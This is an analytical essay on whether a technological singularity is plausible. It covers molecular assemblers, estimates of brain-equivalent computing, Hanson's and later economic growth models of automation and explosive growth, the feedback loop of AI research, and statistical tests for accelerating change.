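Energy would soon run short, and the replicators' exponential growth would flatten into an S-curve within hours. Suppose that placing an atom uses about as much energy as one chemical bond holds, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Building a kilogram of carbon then takes about 25 megajoules. A tonne of replicators building another tonne in 1,000 seconds would draw 25 megawatts and would have to get rid of the heat. Ten doublings later, after less than three hours, they would draw 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear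 reactors, and consume a tonne of suitable chemicals every second.

Errors could stop replication much earlier. If a single misplaced atom ruins a copy but existing replicators keep working, an arm that misplaces one atom in a billion produces working copies 37% of the time, and the doubling time rises from 17 minutes to 37. If the arm misplaces one atom in 100 million, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and doubling takes about six months. A good design would tolerate some faults, but the speed of replication would still depend on an error rate that nobody had measured.

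Drexler's example also assumes that such a replicator can be designed. In his *Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo doubted that a fast, general replicator was possible. Bacteria can copy themselves quickly because other organisms supply them with complex chemicals. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, so Szabo suspected a trade-off between generality and speed. He also thought that diamond-like materials might allow so few designs that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice.

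### The dispute over feasibility

In September 2001 Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, and there is no room for that many arms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would bond to the arm and not come off. Drexler and several colleagues replied that ribosomes and enzymes already assemble molecules precisely without holding every atom.

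Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and cannot make most of the materials that modern technology uses. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes and would press reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley's objection about fingers does not rule out machines that work like a ribosome. But a ribosome makes only proteins, so its existence does not show that dry machinery could carry out a wide range of reactions reliably. Neither man had experiments that could settle this.

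Freitas and Merkle conceded in 2004 that not all researchers accepted that assemblers were possible. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 report on the American nanotechnology programme. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The copying example has to assume values for most of these quantities.

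In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a later post on his blog, Hanson still thought that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. Drexler complained in a later edition of his first book that molecular manufacturing had been taboo in the United States for a decade, and he blamed a public misconception that began with a misreading of the book.

Protein design has since developed much as Drexler hoped. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some had given up hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler argued that design might be easier than prediction, because engineers can choose proteins that fold predictably, while natural proteins did not evolve to be predictable. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, 17 years before DeepMind's AlphaFold program could accurately predict most natural protein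 shapes. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers, and in 2025 his laboratory described working enzymes it had designed from scratch.

Progress beyond proteins has been much slower. Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes since 1989, and a group in Sydney has built small quantum processors by positioning phosphorus atoms in silicon. But the microscope is vastly larger than what it builds, and it cannot build another microscope. By late 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated an assembler.

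### How each technology might lead to the other

Bostrom argued that nanotechnology could lead to superintelligence because assemblers should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. With enough computing power, researchers could let neural networks learn or programs evolve instead of working out intelligence by hand. His intuition was that this might take only a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. If the software proved too hard, nanotechnology would presumably let researchers upload copies of some outstanding human brains and run them faster. If uploading failed as well, the singularity would have to wait until someone solved the software problem.

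In the other direction, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to critics, he suggested that the first intelligent machines might be very good at designing molecular assemblers. The assemblers would copy themselves cheaply and make many products, including computer hardware on which more intelligent machines could run.

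The hard part of this second path is building the first assembler. A superintelligence might finish the design quickly, but someone would have to make the machine with existing tools and find out which reactions work. The delays More described would apply in full until the assembler was built, and Bostrom did not estimate how long they would last.

Bostrom and Vinge both thought that nanotechnology would mainly speed up change in the physical world, and that it would not bring a singularity by itself. Bostrom expected progress with nanotechnology alone to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be a huge task for human engineers, and it would probably take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Vinge expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Bostrom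 thought that superintelligence without nanotechnology might still change important features of the world very quickly, although it would not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

Some enthusiasts also expected the first owners of nanotechnology to leave everyone else far behind. If copying were the only limit, even a day's lead would be overwhelming, since 86 doublings fit into a day and multiply the starting stock by nearly 10²⁶. Sandberg doubted this, because people who can make powerful devices do not necessarily know how to use them well, and designing something useful might be very hard. He expected nanotechnology to develop fast, as computers had, but also to spread fast, because it would be easy and profitable to pass on. Rival groups would have their own prototypes by then. He compared it to nuclear weapons, which the United States had first but could not stop other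 countries from developing.

### How much computing power a brain needs

Many people who expected human-level AI did not expect to need nanotechnology for it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought that ordinary chips would probably be enough. He based his estimate on the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose job resembles something that robots already did:

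1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because a hundredth or a tenth would have sounded just as plausible.

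In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg argued that the retina may not be typical of the brain, because it is unusually regular and highly optimised. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but by his numbers it would be too large. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one large one. Sandberg's own rough count, based on signals between small groups of cells in the cortex, came to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

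In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's number as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. He calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming computing power would double every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

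The table applies two fixed doubling times to several estimates, starting from that 1997 machine. The largest estimate comes from Blue Brain, a Swiss project whose researchers wanted to simulate neurons in much more detail than Bostrom thought necessary.

| Basis of the estimate | Source | Operations per second | Date if power doubles every year | Date if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
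| Volume relative to the retina | Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2010 |
| Signals between groups of cortical cells | Sandberg | 10¹⁶ | 2010 | 2023 |
| Signals at every synapse | Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | 2014 | 2030 |
| Detailed simulation of every neuron | Blue Brain | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2021 | 2045 |

If the right figure is 1,000 times the estimate, a two-year doubling time moves the date by 20 years, as from the first row to the third. That shift is small for such a large error, but nearly as long as Vinge's whole window. In 2015, *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, still put the cost of matching a brain anywhere from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, and the date of parity in a "half-century long haze".

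The date also depends on whose computer has to match the brain. Bostrom's dates were for the best supercomputers, and he thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for similar machines. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he based his date on when the price would fall to about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

### A lot of very fast insects

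Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators on Vinge, thought that more computing power alone would not produce smarter programs. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect in 1998, he wrote, then a million times more speed and memory would only give them "a lot of very fast insects". Smarter programs would need better design methods, which either slow humans would have to invent or programs would have to evolve. Evolution works by trial and error, which is slow if each trial means flying a spacecraft and dangerous if it means running a nuclear power station.

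Bostrom argued that the missing design might be fairly simple. The cortex seems to begin as general-purpose tissue that learns its functions. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. If the brain relies on a few learning rules, researchers need only discover those rules and a suitable starting structure. He estimated that this would take 15 years, but called the figure "a wild guess". A machine that learns can also turn extra computing power into new abilities. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later made the same point, noting that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly.

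In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate, but Bostrom noted in a postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

If machines reached the human level, Bostrom expected superintelligence soon afterwards. Even if the software did not improve, the same mind would think twice as fast each time the hardware doubled in speed. Machines could also copy skills from one another directly, which people cannot do. This is a good argument that machines would think faster, but improving the quality of their thinking would still depend on research, and he did not estimate how quickly that would progress.

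Moravec was more confident that abilities follow computing power. He wrote that AI had progressed poorly from 1960 to 1990 because most programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS, and that the programs improved quickly once their computers did. Hanson objected that Moravec had taken his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, where everyone agreed that processing power was the limit. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought AI was limited mainly by how much programs knew. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

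Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers, whose computers started at 100 MIPS and doubled in power each year, would have enough power for full AI in year 20. If the same money paid for ten researchers with much larger machines, they would have enough power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. His model therefore treated both hardware and human effort as limits. Hanson replied that to complete the model, Moravec needed an economic production function, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given computers would make successful discoveries.

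## What economic models say a runaway would require

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson modeled the whole economy rather than AI research. He noted that consumption per person had been doubling roughly every 35 years and computing power roughly every two, and asked what a new technology would have to do to make the economy grow as fast as computing power. He concluded that it would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone in the world was making.

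### Supply and demand for investment

Hanson used "capital" to mean anything that helps make things people want, including a musician's skills. People use some of their capital to make more capital, and growth depends on how much they use this way and how much new capital that produces.

He treated this as a market in which investment projects create the demand for capital and savers supply it. When projects are ranked from best to worst, each extra one undertaken pays less than the one before. Savers will save a larger share only for a higher return. The market settles where the return on the last project is just enough to persuade the last saver to fund it.

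Technology changes the projects on offer, but Hanson thought that evolution had fixed people's patience and attitude to risk, so he kept the supply curve constant. The curve is nearly flat over a long range and then turns sharply upwards. On the flat part, where he placed the economy of 1998, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and returns hardly change. On the steep part, saving is close to its limit, so better technology raises returns, and growth can become very fast.

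Many projects look far better than the least profitable one worth funding. Hanson argued that they don't already produce fast growth because investors use up most of the extra return in a race to be first. Suppose a new kind of car would return 5% a year if a firm began work in 2010 and 30% if it waited until 2020, when parts are cheaper and the market is larger. If 5% is the going rate, the firm can't wait, because a rival will start in 2010. Hanson's own example was Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems gave it many excellent investment opportunities. Competitors had earlier fought harder for that position because they could see what the winner would get.

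So a technology that made a moderate number of projects much more productive could leave growth unchanged if investors expected it. To raise growth a lot, a technology must create so many good projects that even the worst one investors fund earns a very high return.

Few technologies are useful in enough places to do that, because most production needs many inputs. Free electricity generation would have had only a small effect in the short term, since Hanson thought that most of the price of electricity went to delivery. Computers were getting cheaper fast, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not. An input that improves more slowly than the rest holds back the whole process. Hanson therefore thought it unlikely that any single technology would quickly set off very fast growth, though all new technologies together might produce it in about a century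 and a half.

### Hanson's equations

The model has eight quantities. Hanson took or inferred their 1995 values from growth statistics and standard assumptions, except for the value of i, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | 1995 value |
|---|---|---|
| n | growth rate of world population | 1.4% a year |
| g | growth rate of consumption per person | 2% a year |
| p | rate at which people discount the future | 3% a year |
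| a | aversion to risk, which also sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | return that investors receive | 5% a year |
| A | total return on the worst project undertaken, including benefits to others | 10% a year |
| i | "internality", the share of the total return that investors keep | 0.5 |
| s | share of capital that people use to make more capital | 0.34 |

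Three equations connect them:

- r = p + ag. Savers want compensation for waiting, and more of it if they expect to be richer later.
- r = iA. Investors receive only part of what their projects produce, because other people copy their ideas, for example.
- g + n = sA. Total growth is the share of capital invested multiplied by its return.

Putting the first two together gives iA = p + ag. The third gives g = sA − n, and substituting this leaves iA = p + asA − an. Solving for A and then for g:

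A = (p − an)/(i − as)

g = (sp − in)/(i − as)

The essay gives g as s(p − n)/(i − as), but when a = 1 this expression equals total growth, g + n. It also states the condition p < an, although Hanson's own values give p > an.

As s approaches i/a, the denominator approaches zero and both A and g rise without limit. With the 1995 values, the formula for A becomes (0.5 − s)A = 1.6%, so people will save more only if the return rises steeply:

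| Savings s | Required return A | Investors' return r | Growth per person g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 35 years |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% | 5 years |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% | 11 months |

Saving a little more would not by itself produce 77% growth. People would save 49% only if the worst project they undertook returned 160% a year, and the technology would have to supply enough such projects for a rapidly growing economy. Since s can't exceed 1, i must also be less than a. If a = 1, investment must therefore benefit people other than the investors.

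Hanson dated the runaway to about 2150. The equations imply that s/i, the savings share relative to its limit when a = 1, equals (g + n)/r. This ratio was 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and a straight line through these figures reaches 100% in the 2150s. Hanson called his figures for 1750 very crude, and Bostrom objected in the published commentary that this left only three data points. Bostrom also asked how much the date depended on the assumed values, and it depends on them heavily. With a discount rate of 2% instead of 3%, the line from 1825 to 1995 reaches 100% in the 2060s, and with 4% it does so in the 2240s. Slower population growth also lowers the ratio. If n were 0.9% and nothing else changed, the 1995 figure would be 58%. Hanson did not defend the extrapolation. He said he had meant it to give readers a sense of where the economy stood, and that he was already working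 on a different model of long-run growth.

Another commentator, Billy Brown, thought nanotechnology might make cars cost pennies while measured growth stayed modest. Hanson answered that such a fall in prices would show up as rapid growth in GDP, and Brown eventually conceded the point.

The largest omission from Hanson's model is machines that replace labour. The model treats machines and human skills as a single kind of capital, although people can build more machines much faster than they can raise and train more workers. Nearly every project employs people, so machines that could do any job would raise the return on nearly every project, including the worst. They would also remove the delay of training workers. They are therefore the best candidate for meeting Hanson's condition. Bostrom said something similar about superintelligence combined with nanotechnology. Hanson agreed that both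 might be very widely useful, but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to advanced ones. This question can't be resolved with his model, which takes technology as given.

### Where new ideas come from

Idea-based growth models try to explain it. The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. It adds researchers to the equation for the growth of knowledge given earlier:

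dx/dt = c·L^λ·x^φ

Here x is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". φ again measures whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

When φ is below 1, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and x then grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of L. For example, if λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year when φ = 0.5 and by 0.5% a year when φ = −1.

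The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. In models of this type, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains, population growth ultimately determines long-run growth, while saving more or doing more research mainly raises the level of output. A post on the OECD's AI site, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, cites a calculation that growth would stop within 85 to 250 years if world population fell by 1% a year.

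Machines change the result because an economy can buy more of them as it gets richer. Suppose that machines do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest, that the two inputs combine as M^α·N^(1−α), and that the number of machine researchers M rises in proportion to total output, x·N, where N is the population. The research input is then proportional to x^α·N, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = c·N^λ·x^(φ + λα)

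Automation adds λα to the exponent on x. Growth is steady at λn/(1 − φ − λα), where n is again population growth, if φ + λα is below 1, and explosive if it is above 1. If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year with no automation, 4% with a quarter of research automated and 10% with two fifths automated. Growth becomes explosive once machines do more than half of the research. If φ is −1 instead, automating all research only raises growth from 0.5% to 1% a year.

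Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2017. In their simplest case, a machine's capability replaces the stock of knowledge in the earlier equation, so it runs away only if φ is above 1. In these models, machines that design better machines produce an intelligence explosion only if the feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research, whereas I. J. Good had said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

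### The case for explosive growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the world economy in under three years. It argued that for most of the past 10,000 years a richer world could support more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still. This feedback ended when richer families began having fewer children, which would explain why growth in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. AI could restore it, because extra output would pay for extra digital workers.

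Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, similarly argues that an economy can expand its machines and buildings as it grows, but not its workforce. If digital workers made it possible to expand labor too, doubling every input would more than double output, because the larger economy would also produce more ideas.

Automating production may matter more than automating research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. If a machine produces half its own value each year and the economy reinvests a quarter of all output, the stock of machines grows by 12.5% a year before wear and tear. Like Drexler's replicators, such an economy grows exponentially at a constant rate unless the machines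 also improve.

Other economists have estimated how much automation a runaway would require, and their figures are surprisingly low. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that help one another, such as software and computer hardware, and the economy that funds them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, calculates that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and that automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in final production. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

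These low thresholds depend on how the model combines tasks. Like the research example above, it uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which an abundance of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, and each task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it becomes. But in farming, machines took over most of the labour, food became cheap, and the sector's share of income in rich countries fell to a few per cent. The column acknowledges that the 13% figure assumes no bottlenecks, and that near the threshold an explosion could take many decades to arrive.

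### Weak links

Hanson's bottlenecks are central to the case against a runaway. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the economy as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit the whole. They find that the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so much of the benefit of automation comes from handing more tasks to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. In their model, however, cheap machines make the remaining human tasks the constraint.

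In a simple formula for tasks that substitute poorly for one another, unlimited output in tasks worth a share f of the economy multiplies total output by only 1/(1 − f). Unlimited supplies of something worth 2% of the economy would make people about 2% richer. If half of all tasks became free and instant, output would double once. A tenfold increase would require 90% of tasks. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

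Fast automation could overcome the constraint. By the same formula, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 10% every year, the limit on output rises by 11% every year. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, so much of their disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining work.

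Small differences on that point produce very different forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that one projection by Jones and Tonetti has output 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, a blogger critical of their work, reports in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that their fastest scenario, in which everything improves like computer chips, has growth of 13% a year by 2040. He expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Other forecasts vary just as widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with people who consider world growth of 30% a year plausible.

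### Is the loop in AI research strong enough?

AI research might accelerate before the rest of the economy does, since it involves little physical work. The first numerical test of this with data from 2026 comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

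1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the return is about 1.
2. The second quantity is how much one more point of AI capability adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
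3. Algorithmic efficiency also affects capability. When it rises by a factor of 2.72, the score rises by about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

The product reaches 1 if each point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. The data suggest about 9%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 48% to research effort, but it would have to add 100% to keep progress going at the same pace. The loop helps, but progress would still slow down without more people and computers.

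That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all improvements are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But quadrupling engineers' productivity doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs computers for experiments. If researchers account for a third of the input, as one estimate of spending on training suggests, the gain shrinks to about 3% per point, well below either threshold. The survey answers are probably too high as well. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, and say they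 can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay there. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as efficient. AI may also improve some parts of the training process while others hold back the whole, which would produce only a brief growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help harvest an orchard, in response to researchers who say AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. Acceleration might also be limited to fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and have little effect on the wider economy.

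Yudkowsky's doublings can't keep getting shorter forever, because building and testing a new generation of AI takes some minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead describes progress that starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. It becomes super-exponential while machines take over and shorten each generation, then settles into a much faster exponential as the generation time nears its minimum, and finally reaches a ceiling. Hanson derived a similar outcome from Finney's assumptions in 1998.

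The current speed of progress does not show which of these phases AI research is in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before acceleration is visible. Self-amplification can also arise across an industry when organisations share improvements, even if none of them could sustain it alone.

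## How to test whether change is speeding up

Values for φ and the other quantities in these models have to come from historical records. These records are noisy, and people often approach them with a favourite curve in mind. A fair test takes seven steps, and the first two come before anyone looks at the results:

1. State exactly which claim is being tested.
2. Choose the measures and the dates.
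3. Take logarithms.
4. Estimate the growth rate in successive periods.
5. Test whether the slope has changed.
6. Compare exponential, super-exponential and S-curve fits on data held back from the fitting.
7. Report how uncertain the answer is.

### Choosing the claim and the measures

A test can check for a rising level, a rising percentage rate, or percentage rates that rise together in many technologies. The Singularity's followers usually claimed the last of these. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the popular book *The Second Machine Age* as saying technical progress in general is "improving exponentially". Even if the book is right, exponential improvement shows only that the level is rising, not that the percentage rate is.

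Faster growth in output does not prove faster invention, so a test has to measure whichever of the two the claim is about. The economist William Nordhaus simulated an economy in which machines improve by a constant 10% a year and can replace labour fairly easily. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that economic growth in this model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes, because capital earns a growing share of income.

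It is also easy to mistake a rising input for a rising benefit. According to *What Next?*, a 1999 essay on research goals in computing, hardware was doubling every 18 months while the field's scientific literature doubled only every five years. Neither figure measures what people gained from computers. Numbers of transistors, patents or researchers can grow faster because each improvement needs more of them. The cost of a finished task, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather to a given accuracy, comes closer to measuring the benefit.

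A good measure also keeps the same meaning throughout the record. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly ideal, but Farmer and Lafond note in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised its price. Television sets are a worse measure because their quality has improved enormously. Suppose a product's price falls by 5% a year and its quality rises by 5% a year, but statisticians start adjusting for quality only halfway through the record. Measured progress then jumps from about 5% to about 10% a year, although the actual rate of progress has not changed.

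Choosing technologies because they are famous for improving quickly today builds acceleration into the sample. Even if every technology's growth rate wandered up and down at random, the ones that look fastest now would mostly have been slower earlier. To avoid this, the analyst needs to choose technologies by a written rule and keep those that disappointed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. This suited their aim of forecasting improving technologies, but a test of broad acceleration should keep all 66.

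Gaps in the data cause a similar problem. To avoid having to track every product, many researchers use only record-breaking values, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) recommends for long-term trends. But if their data cover recent products more completely than old ones, they are more likely to have caught the true recent records, which can make progress seem to speed up. A long period without improvement also leaves no points, so the analyst should mark the date up to which the last record still stood.

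### Growth rates and a short series

The slope of a series on a logarithmic scale is its growth rate. The average rate over a period depends only on the first and last values, so an error in either can badly distort it. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% a year for 20 years, but the middle value is measured 20% too low. Growth then appears to speed up from 7.6% a year in the first decade to 12.5% in the second. Using all the points in each period to estimate the rate reduces the effect of a single error.

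Short records are the bigger problem. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares that series with one that doubles every 2 years.

| Year | Accelerating series | Steady series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.8 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 5.42 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 6.88 | 16 | 10.8 |

The accelerating series reaches its fifth value, 16, in year 6.88, when it is 48% above the steady one. If measurements can be wrong by half, an error in a single figure could account for that difference, even though the growth rate has risen sharply, from 41% a year to 61%.

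In practice the comparison is even harder, because nobody knows the steady doubling time beforehand. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the accelerating series gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years, misses none of the five values by more than about 8%, and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms. A very good fit by a steady exponential therefore doesn't show that growth was steady. The same caution applies to other curves. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* reports that a hyperbolic formula accounts for 99.86% of the variation in world output from the year 1 to 1973, but nearly any curve of roughly the right shape will account for most of the variation in figures that rise so much.

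The pattern of the misses is more informative. The first and last values lie above the line and the three in between lie below it, as happens with any series whose growth rate is rising. After ten doublings, the ends are about 70% above the best-fitting line and the middle is about 30% below it, which is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest formal test allows the slope to change at one date and checks whether the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain. This is called the Chow test when the date is known beforehand and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. The manual page *estat sbknown*, for the statistics program Stata, describes it. The test suits a claim such as "progress sped up after 1945", provided that the claim was made before the data were plotted.

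A test for a change in the average growth rate gives far too many false positives if the analyst picks the date of the change because the graph seems to bend there. At the usual 5% level, the test statistic has to exceed about 3.8 if the date is fixed beforehand, but nearly 9 if the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeps the one with the largest statistic. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests that allow for this search and applies them to American labour productivity.

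These tests can't detect a change near either end of the record, because too few observations lie beyond it. Stata's documentation for *estat sbsingle* cites a recommendation to exclude 15% at each end. For a record from 1900 to 1998, this means the tests can't cover changes after about 1983, the years that mattered most to the Extropians. Data revisions are another problem. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found that conclusions about a slowdown in Canada varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones.

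### Why a curve needs a model of its errors

No historical record lies exactly on a curve, so every fit leaves errors. An analyst who says nothing about those errors can fit any curve, because whatever the curve misses counts as error. To test a curve, the analyst has to say how large the errors should be, how they are distributed, and whether one error makes the next more likely.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds that when growth depends on size, a random shock also affects all later growth. Suppose a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 2% a year. After 40 years, the quantity will be 5 times its original size. If a lucky discovery raises the starting size by 10%, the quantity will instead be 9.2 times the original size, and if a setback lowers the starting size by 10%, it will be 3.2 times the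 original size. Under plain exponential growth, the same shocks would leave it just 10% higher or lower at every later date.

The usual method, least squares, adds a separate random error to each observation of a smooth process. Roodman shows that this is inconsistent if a shock in one period changes growth in the next. The error over ten years then follows a different distribution from the error over five, but the method assumes the same kind of error for both, so it is likely to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Roodman instead builds small shocks into the growth equation at every moment, as economists do when they model financial prices. This matters most for population and output, because a famine or an epidemic can change their path for centuries.

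Farmer and Lafond make a related choice for single technologies by treating shocks to cost as lasting. A better production process lowers every later cost, unlike a misread price, which affects only one observation. Cost then follows a random walk with a constant average rate of improvement. They also find that a fast year tends to be followed by another fast one. Improvement can therefore be fast or slow for long stretches without any change in the underlying rate.

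In their data, solar panel costs fell by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, and the yearly change had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With that much variation, and the correlation between years that best matches their forecasts, chance alone would typically make the rates in the two halves of the record differ by about 7 percentage points. Improvement would have to rise from about 3% a year in the first half to 17% in the second before a standard test could rule out chance.

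### Comparing curves on data held back

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, counts 16 uses of S-curves and 9 of exponentials in the studies it covers. Because the choice is often habitual, an analyst should fit both, plus at least one super-exponential curve, and check which predicts data left out of the fitting.

A good fit to past data is a poor guide, because curves that fit the same data can give very different forecasts. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fits both an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity to the same carbon dioxide figures, and calls the two fits "almost undistinguishable". The second curve reaches infinity in 2304 when fitted to figures from 1850 to 1954, and in 2132 when fitted to figures from 1959 to 2009.

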